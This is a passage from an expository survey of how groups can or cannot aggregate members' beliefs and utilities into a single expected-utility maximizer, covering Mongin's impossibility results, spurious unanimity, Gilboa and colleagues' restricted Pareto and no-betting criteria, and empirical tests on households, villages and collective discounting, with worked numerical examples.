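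Savage's framework has no lotteries to mix, so in 1995 Mongin derived the weighted sum using Savage's assumption that one can always divide an event into less likely parts. The rest of the algebra is much the same as with lotteries.

### Shared beliefs and shared goals

The formula also shows when a group can succeed. If all the members have the same probabilities $p$, then

$$\sum_i w_i\,p(s)\,u_i(x) = p(s)\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

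The right-hand side is now a product of the required kind, with $q = p$ and $v = \sum_i w_iu_i$. The group adopts the shared belief and takes a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out that by using lotteries, Harsanyi assumed that everyone agreed on the probabilities.

If instead all the members have the same utility function $u$, then

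$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u(x) = \Big[\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\Big]u(x).$$

This is also a product. The group's utility function is $u$, and if the weights add up to one, its probabilities are the weighted arithmetic average of its members' probabilities (linear pooling). A team whose members share a goal but have different beliefs can therefore be a single expected-utility maximizer without overruling a unanimous preference or ignoring any member.

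Suppose two geologists care only about their company's profit. One thinks the chance of oil is 20%, and the other thinks it is 60%. A well would gain \$3 million if there is oil and lose \$1 million if it is dry. The first geologist calculates an expected loss of \$200,000, and the second an expected gain of \$1.4 million. If they weight their beliefs equally, they act on a probability of 40%, which gives an expected gain of \$600,000, so they drill. Averaging their expected profits gives the same figure.

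The team has to use an arithmetic average of its members' probabilities. If it pooled them geometrically, as the oil companies with exponential utilities did, it would sometimes act against every member's preference. Both companies with the pipeline bet thought there was a 20% chance of cancellation, but the geometric pool gave 29%. That made sense for them because they had bet on the route, but two forecasters with the same beliefs who work for one company have no such bet. If the company could pay 25 cents for a claim to \$1 if the pipeline is cancelled, both forecasters would want it to refuse, but a company that acted on the geometric pool would buy.

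The members must agree on the utility of every outcome that the options could produce. If one geologist also wants credit for proposing the well, the two assign different utilities to "oil, and she gets the credit", and the impossibility result applies again. The exception also covers only choices that the team makes at one moment, because when new evidence arrives, averaging the members' updated beliefs can give a different result from updating their average.

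Hylland and Zeckhauser's first condition removes the exception for teams with a shared goal. A rule that must combine beliefs without using utilities has to treat such a team like any other group. Since the rule must use one member's beliefs when goals conflict, it must do the same for the team. A procedure for a team can therefore use linear pooling only if it does not also have to work for groups whose members want different things.

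### Ben and Carla again

The impossibility result seems to conflict with the theory of syndicates. Ben and Carla, who disagree about how much oil is likely, acted as one individual whose density was the average of theirs. Each wants money for himself or herself, so they don't share a goal.

The explanation is that Wilson's test covers fewer choices. It concerns how the pair ranks joint projects by total payoff, assuming the partners divide the money in the best way in each state. The impossibility result also covers how the pair ranks the divisions. Ben's best share shrinks as the amount of oil grows, so this ranking changes with the state, just as the couple's ranking of trips does. An observer can therefore treat Ben and Carla as a single maximizer only if he sees which projects they buy but not how their contract divides the money.

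Similarly, the couple would look coherent to an observer who offered them only trips that don't depend on the election. Each spouse's probabilities for the election add up to one, so they drop out, and the couple ranks the trips by the sum of the two utilities. The conflict appears only when an option's outcome depends on the election, whose odds the spouses disagree about.

### What dictatorship means

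Economists call a member a dictator if the group's ranking is the same as hers. Mongin calls a member a probability dictator if the group's probabilities are the same as hers, a utility dictator if the group's utility function is the same as hers up to its zero point and unit, and an overall dictator if both are. In the results of 1989 and 1995, the members' beliefs and utilities are fixed, so a dictator's ranking matches the group's, but she need not have any power over it. If the spouses changed their minds about the election, the group's ranking might match the other spouse's. The word "dictator" fits better under Hylland and Zeckhauser's rule, because the group follows the dictator's beliefs whatever she and the other members believe.

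For two members who differ in both respects, the rankings that remain possible depend on which form of the Pareto principle the group satisfies:

| What the group does | Expected-utility rankings it can have |
|---|---|
| It is indifferent whenever both members are | Either member's, or the reverse of either |
| It prefers whatever both members strictly prefer | Either member's |
| It also prefers an option when one member strictly prefers it and the other is indifferent | None |

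Even a dictatorship fails the last condition. Suppose the couple always follows the preferences of the tennis player, who is indifferent between staying home and a draw with a two-sevenths chance of the Bahamas and a five-sevenths chance of Paris. The couple is then indifferent too. But the draw is worth 6 to the shopper and staying home is worth 0, so the couple is indifferent to a change that would benefit one member without hurting the other.

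"Differ" here excludes the case of two members with exactly opposite utility functions, such as players in a game where one wins whatever the other loses. These members can sometimes have a joint ranking that matches neither member's own, because one function is a multiple of the other and so the two coefficients in the proof don't have to be zero.

### Larger groups

With more than two members, the last step of the proof becomes

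$$\sum_i w_i\big[q(s) - p_i(s)\big]u_i(x) = 0.$$

The strength of the conclusion depends on how diverse the members are. Suppose first that for each member, there are two lotteries between which only she has a preference. Then every coefficient must be zero, so every member with nonzero weight must have the same probabilities as the group. If the siblings have another sister who also puts the chance of oil at 80%, the three of them can give the two sisters' utilities any weights, but they must give their brother's utilities no weight. This is weaker than dictatorship, because the group can follow several members who share the same probabilities.

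Conversely, when beliefs are diverse, meaning that no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others' (with negative weights allowed), all the members with any weight must have the same utility function, apart from its scale and possibly its sign. For instance, if two of three partners share a goal and the third has a different one, the group can pool the beliefs of the first two. When utilities are diverse too, only one member can have any weight, so the group has to copy that person. The same is true when utilities are diverse and beliefs are not, as long as no two members have the same beliefs.

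A group whose beliefs and utilities both lack this diversity can sometimes find a real compromise, as Mongin's 1995 paper noted. Suppose the couple has a daughter, and the three have these views:

| | Chance that the government wins | Bahamas | Paris | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis player | 0.7 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| Shopper | 0.3 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Daughter | 0.1 | 7 | −7 | 0 |

With equal weights, the family's score for the Bahamas is $7 - 1.2 + 0.7 = 6.5$ if the government wins and $3 - 2.8 + 6.3 = 6.5$ if it loses. Its score for Paris is −0.5 in both cases. The family is therefore a single maximizer that gives the government a 50% chance of winning and assigns 13 to the Bahamas and −1 to Paris, though no member has that belief or those utilities. With most other weights, the daughter's views would not cancel the effect of her parents' bet as they do here, and the family would not be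 a single maximizer.

Compromises like this are possible because the family considers only two states and three options. Three beliefs about two states cannot be diverse in the theorem's sense, and neither can three utility functions for three options. With enough states and outcomes, almost any small differences among the members will make them diverse in that sense.

### How much disagreement it takes

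The impossibility holds however small the disagreement is. The couple would still face it if the tennis player put the chance of a government win at 51% and the shopper put it at 49%. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds similar sensitivity to small disagreements even when the members and the group can leave some options unranked.

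But the size of the disagreement matters for predicting what the couple will do. With probabilities of 51% and 49%, the plan that sends them to the Bahamas if the government wins and to Paris if it loses is worth 3.14 to each spouse, while the coin toss is still worth 3. An observer who treated the couple as a single maximizer that thinks the election is even and values each trip at 6 would wrongly predict indifference between the plan and the toss. He would be right about most other choices, because his error matters only when two options are nearly tied. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the same description is badly wrong, since the plan is worth almost three times as much as the toss. The theorem rules out an exact match between a group and a single maximizer, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are.

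Economists routinely judge institutions such as financial markets by whether some alternative would give everyone a higher expected utility. Baccelli and Pivato (2020) point out in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* that the theorem also calls this standard into question, because people in such markets often have different beliefs.

### Utility that depends on the state

The proof assumes that the group values an outcome equally in every state. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin examined what happens without this assumption. Economists already had reasons to doubt the assumption for individuals, since people buying life insurance may value money differently depending on whether they live or die. Mongin's main example is an insurer who asks a panel of experts which new policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities, so he asks them to rank the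 policies and tries to combine their rankings into one.

Without the assumption, a solution always exists. In each state $s$, the group can assign the outcome $x$ the number

$$v_s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x)$$

and rank acts by the sum of these numbers over the states. If all the weights are positive, the group's ranking satisfies every form of the Pareto principle in the table above. It is also complete and transitive and obeys independence. For the couple, these numbers are the scores in the election table. A couple that followed them would never want a random draw between two options that it would reject separately, as the couple with the veto rule did. Someone who only wants to predict the couple's choices among plans that depend on the election needs nothing more.

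The cost is that the couple's choices no longer identify its probabilities. Each $v_s(x)$ combines a probability with a utility, and an observer can separate them however he likes:

| Assumed chance that the government wins | Utilities of the Bahamas and Paris if it wins | Utilities of the Bahamas and Paris if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.2, −5.2 | −5.2, 17.2 |
| 0.1 | 86, −26 | −2.9, 9.6 |

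Both rows imply the same choices. Ana's choices about the oil well had a similar ambiguity, which Savage's convention removed by giving each outcome the same utility in every state. That convention doesn't work here because no description with the same utilities in every state fits the couple's choices. We therefore can't learn from those choices what the couple believes about the election, or even whether it has beliefs. Mongin wrote that in this case "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

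Mongin then tried a theory that keeps state-dependent utility but still determines the probabilities. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed in 1983 that an observer also ask how the agent would rank acts if it held specified probabilities. The observer can infer the agent's utilities in each state from the answers, and then infer its probabilities from its actual choices. Mongin conceded that an agent might not be able to make sense of being asked what it would prefer if it had somebody else's beliefs.

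When he required the group to respect unanimity in these hypothetical rankings as well as the actual ones, part of the impossibility returned. Suppose both spouses imagine that the government has an even chance of winning the election. With equal weights in this hypothetical ranking, the couple values both trips at 6 whoever wins. But the actual scores if the government wins are 8.6 for the Bahamas and −2.6 for Paris, and no probability can convert two equal values into these different scores.

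In general, let $c_i$ be member $i$'s weight in the hypothetical ranking. In any state where the members' utilities are diverse, comparing the two rankings gives

$$c_i\,q(s) = w_i\,p_i(s) \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

If a member has some weight in both rankings, the group's probabilities must be proportional to hers across all such states, but they need not be in the remaining states. Mongin imagines an adventurous vacationer who cares whether he goes rock climbing or canoeing, and a quiet one who cares whether he has a picnic or a swim. In good weather their preferences are diverse. In bad weather both are indifferent among all four activities, so this result doesn't restrict how likely the group considers different kinds of bad weather.

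Even so, two agents have little room for compromise. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) found the exact conditions under which a compromise exists when an observer can identify the agents' state-dependent utilities, and called these conditions "very restrictive". Larger groups have more room, as Mongin showed with an example of three experts and three states in which each expert rules out a different state. The group considers all three states equally likely and satisfies unanimity in both kinds of ranking, but neither its beliefs nor its utilities match those of any expert.

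Mongin concluded that state-dependent utility does not solve the insurer's problem. If the insurer wants to rank policies by expected utility, using his own probabilities, he may have to overrule his experts when they agree. Mongin had a "highly qualified" preference for letting the insurer overrule them, because experts can agree on a policy without good evidence for the beliefs behind their choice.

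## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs (from 1997)

Alice and Bob both prefer $y$ to $x$, but no shared belief would justify that choice for both of them. With Alice's utilities, $y$ is better only if the chance of state 1 is below 25%. With Bob's, it is better only if the chance is above 50%. The impossibility results assume that a group must follow agreements like this one. Mongin (2015) argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that it need not. He called agreement "spurious unanimity" when it arises because the members' disagreements about facts and about values cancel out. He wrote the paper for a conference in 1997, and other economists built on it long before a journal published it.

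### Mongin's bridge

In Mongin's example, an international organization offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbor. One group of citizens expects the neighbor's products and people to pour in and sweep away the old way of life, which this group dislikes. The other group values the old way of life. It thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbor's businesses, so it expects only a little more convenience. Mongin gives no figures, but suppose both groups assign 0 to having no bridge and otherwise hold these views:

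| | Chance that the old way of life disappears | Utility if it disappears | Utility if it survives | Expected utility of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernizers | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Traditionalists | 0.1 | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |

Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin held that their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it. In his view, whoever decides for a group needs reasons, and the fact that people prefer something is not in itself a reason. The reasons must come from the members, because the decider should not add his own values. Here the members' reasons contradict each other, and the Pareto principle has no rule for choosing between them, so the organization is free to build the bridge or not.

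Unlike the impossibility results, this argument does not assume that the group maximizes expected utility.

Even a small disagreement about the facts can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose one sibling puts the chance of oil at 30% and the other at 20%. The event that either there is oil, or the tract is dry and a fair die shows 1 or 2, then has a probability of 53% for the first sibling and 47% for the second. A bet could give the family house to the first sibling if this event happens and to the second otherwise. If both siblings want the house, both will prefer this bet to the reverse one. Mongin showed that in Savage's framework, any difference between two people's probabilities produces infinitely many cases of this kind, provided they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

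### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each also believes that he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At exactly 85%, his expected utility from fighting is

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10,$$

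so he fights. He would back down if he thought his chance was below five-sixths, or about 83%. The two men can't both have a chance that high, so if they agreed on the odds, whatever the odds were, at least one of them would back down. In an earlier draft, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) pointed out that society may be unable to say which of the two is wrong, but it can be sure that at least one is.

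They claim that the agreement between the gentlemen can't be the reason for society to rank the duel above no duel. They do not conclude that society should stop the duel, since it might have other grounds for allowing duels or hold no view on them. An obituary of Mongin in *Social Choice and Welfare* gives a larger case with the same structure, a war that both sides are confident of winning.

Spurious unanimity can also affect how a group chooses its decision procedure. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which some voters favor an amendment, the others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it. Someone then proposes requiring a two-thirds majority for amendments. Both sides support the rule because each expects to win under it, but they can't both have two-thirds of the voters. If five of nine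 voters favor the amendment, it fails under the rule that its supporters helped adopt.

### Following only agreement about the odds

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proposed that a group should follow its members only where they agree on the relevant probabilities. They call an act a lottery if its outcome depends only on events to which all members give the same probability. A coin toss between the Bahamas and Paris is a lottery for the vacationing couple, but a plan that depends on the election is not. The restricted Pareto principle requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

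Suppose the members and the group all maximize subjective expected utility, and that events can be divided as finely as one likes. The restricted principle then holds exactly when there are numbers $w_i$ and $a_i$ such that, apart from a constant in the utility function,

$$u_0 = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad P_0 = \sum_i a_i P_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

Here $u_0$ and $P_0$ are the group's utility function and probabilities. Both are linear combinations of the members'.

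The proof starts with an event that every member thinks has an even chance of happening. Each member is indifferent between getting $x$ if it happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and getting the reverse, so the group must be indifferent too. Unless the group is also indifferent between $x$ and $y$ themselves, it must give the event an even chance.

Now suppose that every member thought events $E$ and $F$ equally likely, but the group thought $F$ more likely. A theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that there is an event whose probability, for each member and for the group, is the average of the probabilities of $E$ and of not-$F$. Each member gives this event the probability

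$$\tfrac12 P_i(E) + \tfrac12\big(1 - P_i(F)\big) = \tfrac12,$$

but the group gives it less than one-half, which contradicts what the first step established. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of its members' probabilities. Since one can average events in this way, the dependence must be linear, much as in Harsanyi's proof.

Lyapunov's theorem also implies that for every probability there is an event to which all the members assign that probability. By the argument above, the group assigns it the same probability. One can use these events to build any lottery with finitely many outcomes, so Harsanyi's 1955 theorem applies to the utilities.

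The principle refers only to events on which the members agree, yet it determines how the group must form beliefs about events on which they disagree. It also justifies the procedure that chose $x$ for Alice and Bob, which averaged their probabilities and utilities separately. The group is a single expected-utility maximizer, but as a result it sometimes rejects what every member wants. For example, with equal weights on the two gentlemen's utilities, the duel scores −4 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel whatever it believes about the odds.

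The theorem leaves the weights open, and those for beliefs need not match those for utilities. They may even be negative. Two siblings who put the chance of oil at 80% and 40% could form a group that puts it at 95%, with weights of 1.375 and −0.375. Conditions like those that exclude negative weights in Harsanyi's theorem exclude them here too, and stricter ones rule out a group that copies a single member. (Agreement on probabilities can still mislead a group whose members have different private information, a problem that Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call complementary ignorance.)

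### Telling a bet from a shared risk

The restricted principle ignores some agreements that look sound. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) describes Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a company that will net \$10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial \$1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and doesn't mind risk, puts the chance at 30%. He offers to supply the \$1 million in return for half the profit. They disagree about the odds, so the deal is not a lottery in the sense of the 2004 theorem. But they don't trade because they disagree. Agnes can gain \$5 million and can't lose anything. Barry gains \$5 million or loses \$1 million, so he comes out ahead on average if the chance of success is above one-sixth. Both would still want the deal if they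 shared either Barry's belief or Agnes's.

Ann and Bill have \$1 each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than \$100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Neither minds risk, so Ann bets her dollar that it will and Bill bets his that it won't. Ann gains on average only if the chance is above one-half, and Bill only if it is below, so no shared belief would make both of them want the bet.

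The no-betting condition allows a switch from one option to another if everyone affected prefers it given their actual beliefs, and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it. Agnes and Barry's deal meets this condition, but Ann and Bill's bet does not. Whether a plan passes depends on what the group would give up for it. The couple's plan to go to the Bahamas if the government wins and to Paris if it loses passes when the alternative is staying home, because both spouses would want it if they both thought the government had an even chance of winning. The plan fails when the alternative is a coin toss between the two trips.

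Gilboa and colleagues prove that a switch has no supporting belief exactly when, for some welfare weights, it doesn't raise the weighted sum of utilities in any state. With equal weights, the duel lowers the sum from 0 to −4 whoever wins, so it has no supporting belief, whatever the odds. The condition identifies which unanimous preferences a group should respect, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked, so it doesn't make the group an expected-utility maximizer.

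Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed another criterion in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014). As Nakada and colleagues define it, an arrangement is belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under every weighted average of the members' beliefs, when everyone is assumed to hold that average. For Ann and Bill, these beliefs run from one-third to two-thirds. Their bet moves \$2 between two people who don't mind risk, so it is efficient under all these beliefs, and so is keeping the money. If a broker charges each of them 10 cents, they still want the bet, but it is now inefficient under every belief in the range. Under any of these beliefs, if both held it, they could divide the whole \$2 in a way that gave each of them more on average.

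For Agnes and Barry, the range runs from 30% to 90%. Abandoning the company is inefficient throughout that range, because their deal would make both better off. The deal is also inefficient, because Agnes dislikes risk and Barry doesn't mind it, so under any shared belief both would gain if he bought her out for a suitable fixed sum. With their actual beliefs they might never agree on a price, since she thinks her half of the profit is worth \$4.5 million on average and he thinks the whole company is worth \$2.3 million. The no-betting condition compares the deal with having no company, while belief-neutral efficiency compares it with every other way of dividing the money.

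The two criteria also differ over which beliefs count. Under the no-betting condition, the supporting belief may lie outside the range of the members' own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue that if each member may be wrong, all of them may be. Allowing such beliefs makes the condition easy to satisfy. Suppose the broker changes the bet, taking 20 cents from each of Ann and Bill but leaving each \$5 ahead if the price is exactly \$100. Both think this has a 1% chance. Under every belief between theirs, at least one of them loses on average. But both would want the bet under a shared belief that gave the exact price a 10% chance and split the rest evenly, so the bet satisfies the condition. It would fail if the supporting belief had to lie within the members' range.

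Mongin's bridge passes even with that requirement. If everyone thought the old way of life had a 10% chance of disappearing, the bridge would be worth 1.4 to the modernizers and 0.4 to the traditionalists. The traditionalists may be mistaken, but the modernizers' gain doesn't depend on it. The bridge fails the stricter test in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014), which requires everyone to prefer the option under every member's belief, because it is worth −4.4 to the traditionalists under the modernizers' belief. Still, the 10% case shows that an agreement reached for conflicting reasons isn't always a bet, and Mongin's verdict on the bridge seems too harsh on these figures.

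### In defense of following every agreement

Members may well object to a group that overrules all of them. Suppose one spouse puts the government's chances at 90% and the other at 10%, and the couple averages their beliefs and utilities equally. The couple is then indifferent between the election plan and the coin toss, and may choose the toss. But each spouse values the plan at 8.6 and the toss at 3, and nothing prevents them from replacing a rule that neither likes.

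One can reply that the plan brings the couple no benefit overall, since the spouses' utilities add up to 6 whoever wins the election. Suppose the plan also involved extra bookings that lowered each spouse's utility by 1. The total would then be 4 whoever won, compared with 6 for the toss, yet both spouses would still prefer the plan. This is a good argument against the plan for an adviser who cares about the total, but it won't persuade the spouses, each of whom expects to be the one who gains. A group can keep to the restricted principle only if somebody has the authority to overrule the members or if they have bound themselves beforehand, so an observer shouldn't expect a partnership that acts by consent to follow it.

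Gilboa and colleagues think the 2004 theorem suits decisions a country must make as a whole, such as whether to go to war or use nuclear power. The no-betting condition is meant for trades, which people can make without a collective decision. Even for trades, a bet that fails the condition is not called an improvement, but it isn't banned either. In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), Gilboa said the aim was to rethink economists' standard analysis. According to the article, the paper offers no practical advice on regulating markets.

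Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse defended the unrestricted principle on different grounds. As Mongin and Pivato summarize their case, every preference concerns an uncertain prospect, because even a supposedly final outcome has uncertain consequences. It is therefore arbitrary to respect people's agreement about outcomes but not about prospects. The same difficulty affects the restricted principle. A coin toss between the trips counts as a lottery because both spouses agree on its probabilities. But suppose the shopper dislikes the Bahamas mainly because she expects a hurricane, and the tennis player considers a hurricane very unlikely. If the list of outcomes distinguishes "Bahamas with a hurricane" from "Bahamas without one", the spouses no longer agree on the probabilities, and the toss no longer counts as a lottery. The preferences the group must respect therefore depend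 on how finely the outcomes are described.

Mongin and Pivato reply that this argument supports the unrestricted principle only if the alternative is to consider outcomes alone, and that compromises between the two exist. Mongin had called a similar argument "powerful" in 1997, but drew the opposite lesson, that agreement can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics who want only the first effect and sentimentalists who want only the second may all support the bridge. Mongin would not treat their agreement as binding either.

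Taken that far, the objection would discredit most ordinary compromises. Gilboa and colleagues don't take it that far in 2014. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can trade fruit without either being mistaken, because tastes can't be wrong. Agreements of this kind also don't stop a group from acting as a single maximizer.

The hardest objection concerns how an observer would tell beliefs from tastes. Ann values a dollar paid only if oil is expensive at two-thirds, and a dollar paid only if oil is cheap at one-third. Bill's values are the reverse. If we replace "a dollar when oil is expensive" with "an apple" and "a dollar when oil is cheap" with "a banana", the mathematics is the same as in the fruit trade. On the view that probabilities are only part of a formula that describes choices, the bet and the fruit trade do not differ.

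Gilboa and colleagues grant that this view is coherent but find it unhelpful. People ask experts what the climate in Greenland will be like in twenty years, but not what their own tastes should be. They also criticize one another's probability estimates and revise their own when they learn something. The no-betting condition also has a practical advantage, because an observer can apply it by knowing people's utilities without knowing their beliefs. A regulator might specify these utilities for a pension fund.

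But utilities can be as hard to establish as beliefs. Suppose Ann drives a truck, Bill works on an oil rig, and both think the chance of expensive oil is one-half. A dollar is worth twice as much to Ann when fuel is expensive, and twice as much to Bill when oil is cheap and his job is at risk. They would make the same trade at the same odds, but now it insures both of them. An observer who assumed that a dollar was always worth the same to them would mistake the trade for a bet based on different beliefs.

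*Spurious unanimity revisited* argues that preferences may contain enough information after all, provided the observer looks beyond the two options. To learn why the spouses like the election plan, the observer could ask each of them which trip they prefer, and whether they would rather receive a prize if the government wins or if it loses. Their answers would reveal the double disagreement, as long as the prize is worth the same to them either way. Ann and Bill's answers about cash prizes would not distinguish the insurance from the bet, so the observer would have to find out that she drives a truck and he works on a rig.

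## How households and laboratory groups choose (1994–2015)

Economists who study real households can rarely question each spouse about elections and prizes. They usually have only a record of what the household bought and what everything cost. This is enough to test whether the household acts as one maximizer, because a single utility function restricts how purchases can respond to prices.

### Couples and their purchases

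Suppose that coffee becomes a dollar dearer and the household receives just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. Let $S_{jk}$ be the change in purchases of good $j$ when the price of good $k$ rises slightly and the household is compensated in this way, per dollar of the rise. If $q_j$ is the quantity of good $j$, $p_k$ is the price of good $k$ and $x$ is total spending, then

$$S_{jk} = \frac{\partial q_j}{\partial p_k} + q_k\,\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial x}.$$

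A household that maximizes one utility function has $S_{jk} = S_{kj}$ for every pair of goods, a condition called Slutsky symmetry. If raising the price of coffee by a dollar makes the household buy two more packets of tea, raising the price of tea by a dollar must make it buy two more packets of coffee. Let $e$ be the least the household can spend and still reach its present utility. A small rise in the price of good $j$ raises $e$ in proportion to the quantity bought, so $q_j = \partial e/\partial p_j$. $S_{jk}$ and $S_{kj}$ are therefore both the second derivative of $e$ with respect to $p_j$ and $p_k$.

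An efficient couple with fixed weights has a single utility function, so symmetry holds. But prices can affect the weights. Suppose that a rise in the price of tennis lessons makes the tennis player more dependent on the shopper's income, which gives the shopper more say, while a rise in the price of clothes has no such effect. With fixed weights, the couple would respond to either price rise by buying two more units of the other good. Because the weights shift, they might buy three more units of clothes when lessons become more expensive, but still only two more lessons when clothes do.

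Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out how much of symmetry survives if one assumes only that the household's decisions are efficient, however its members reach them. For a couple, the responses must have the form

$$S_{jk} = \sigma_{jk} + a_j b_k, \qquad \sigma_{jk} = \sigma_{kj}.$$

Here $b_k$ is the effect of price $k$ on the weights, and $a_j$ is the effect of a change in the weights on purchases of good $j$. The correction has this form because prices can affect the couple's bargaining only through one number, the ratio of the two weights. With four goods or fewer, any departure from symmetry can be written this way, so a test needs data on at least five goods.

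Browning and Chiappori applied both conditions to a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. People living alone passed the test of ordinary symmetry and couples failed it, but the couples passed the weaker test. The single people matter here because economists often find violations of symmetry, and the fault may lie with the formula they fitted to the data. As the same method did not reject symmetry for single people, the couples' failure probably has something to do with there being two of them. The couples look efficient, but not like one maximizer with constant weights. (The evidence for efficiency is less direct, since a weaker condition is easier to pass and an inefficient couple might pass it too.)

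Some households are inefficient. In *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (1996), Christopher Udry studied farming families in Burkina Faso in which wives and husbands controlled separate plots. The families farmed the wives' plots much less intensively than similar plots the husbands controlled. Udry estimated that the families lost about 6% of their output by not dividing labor and fertilizer better among the plots. No pair of welfare weights can explain this loss, because the spouses could have shared a larger harvest.

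### Villages that share their harvests

A village offers a different test. When harvests fail on different farms in different years, households can insure one another with gifts and loans. Suppose that they share beliefs, are equally patient and have the same exponential utility function. Borch's condition for efficient sharing then implies that household $i$'s consumption in year $t$ is the village average plus a constant that depends on its welfare weight:

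$$c_{it} = \bar c_t + k_i.$$

Once we know the village average, the household's own harvest should tell us nothing more about how much it consumes.

Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, tested the full-insurance model in three poor villages in India's semi-arid south, using a survey that followed about 40 households in each. Townsend rejected the model statistically but found it a "surprisingly good benchmark". Household consumption rose and fell with the village average, and a household's own income, sickness and unemployment had little further effect.

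A rejection is hard to interpret because the test checks efficiency and constant weights together. If a household eats more after a good harvest of its own, its neighbors may have failed to share risk with it, or they may have raised its weight to keep it sharing. Economists have modelled the second possibility and found that the best arrangement resembles a loan that the lender occasionally forgives. Their model fitted data from three villages in the same survey better than models of full insurance or no insurance did. Such a village gains as much from sharing as it can when households are free to leave, but its weights change, so it isn't a single maximizer.

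An efficient village can also fail the test because its households differ in risk tolerance. Suppose one household is twice as risk-tolerant as another, and their total consumption rises by 300 rupees in a good year. Efficient sharing gives the more tolerant household 200 rupees of this and the other 100. Under a test that assumes equal tolerance, each should get 150. If the more tolerant household also grows the riskier crop, its income rises most in the same years, and a researcher using this test will mistake its extra 50 rupees for a failure to share.

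Maurizio Mazzocco and Shiv Saini developed a test that avoids this mistake in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (2012). Using data from rural India, they strongly rejected the assumption that all households have the same risk preferences. When they imposed that assumption, they rejected efficient risk sharing within both villages and castes. When they dropped it, they rejected efficient sharing only within villages, which suggests that people share risk within castes. Whether economists find a single maximizer can therefore depend on which group they test.

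Passing the test shows only that a caste's consumption fits one set of weights. The caste may never have made a joint decision. Its households might share grain efficiently but fail to act as one in a land dispute with another village, where they would have to agree on a strategy and stop members from making separate deals.

The equation for consumption also assumed that households are equally patient. Fafchamps and Shrinivas (2022), in *Risk Pooling and Precautionary Saving in Village Economies*, relaxed this assumption and allowed the group to save between years. If some households are more patient than others, an efficient village gives the more patient ones a growing share of its consumption. The weights on households' utilities in later years therefore depend on how heavily each household discounts the future.

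### A patient spouse and an impatient one

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 counts a benefit next year as worth 0.9 of the same benefit now, a benefit in two years as worth 0.81, and so on. Suppose that the tennis player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the shopper one of 0.5. Both like the lake near their home, and each values a day there at 1. With equal welfare weights, the couple discounts as follows:

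| | Tennis player | Shopper | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| In two years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| In three years | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

The couple can spend ten days at the lake in year two or thirteen days in year three. Planning now, they value the first option at $10 \times 0.53 = 5.3$ and the second at $13 \times 0.427 = 5.55$, so they decide to wait. When year two arrives, they add up their utilities again with equal weights. Ten days that year are worth 10 and thirteen days a year later are worth $13 \times 0.7 = 9.1$, so they abandon the plan and go at once.

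The couple's weights have changed because the original plan implicitly gave the tennis player more influence over later years. Both spouses have the same preferences as before, with the tennis player wanting to wait and the shopper not wanting to. Seen from year two, the original plan weights the tennis player's utility by 0.81 and the shopper's by 0.25. If the couple kept those weights, they would keep to the plan and be a single maximizer, but the shopper might object that she counts for less than a third as much as her spouse.

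In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (working paper 2011, journal article 2015), Jackson and Yariv proved that the couple's conflict is general. They consider a group whose members all experience the same stream of consumption, like the days the couple spends at the lake together. Each member has a constant discount factor, and at least two of these factors differ. If the group ranks streams by a smooth utility function, follows its members' unanimous preferences and is time consistent, then its discount factor must equal some member's, and its utility for each period's consumption can depend only on members who have that discount factor. So if no two members have the same discount factor, one of them is a dictator.

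A compromise discount factor of 0.7 would make the couple overrule both spouses. Consider a change of plans that adds 4.7 days at the lake this year, removes 14 next year and adds 10 the year after. To someone with discount factor $\delta$, the change is worth

$$4.7 - 14\delta + 10\delta^2.$$

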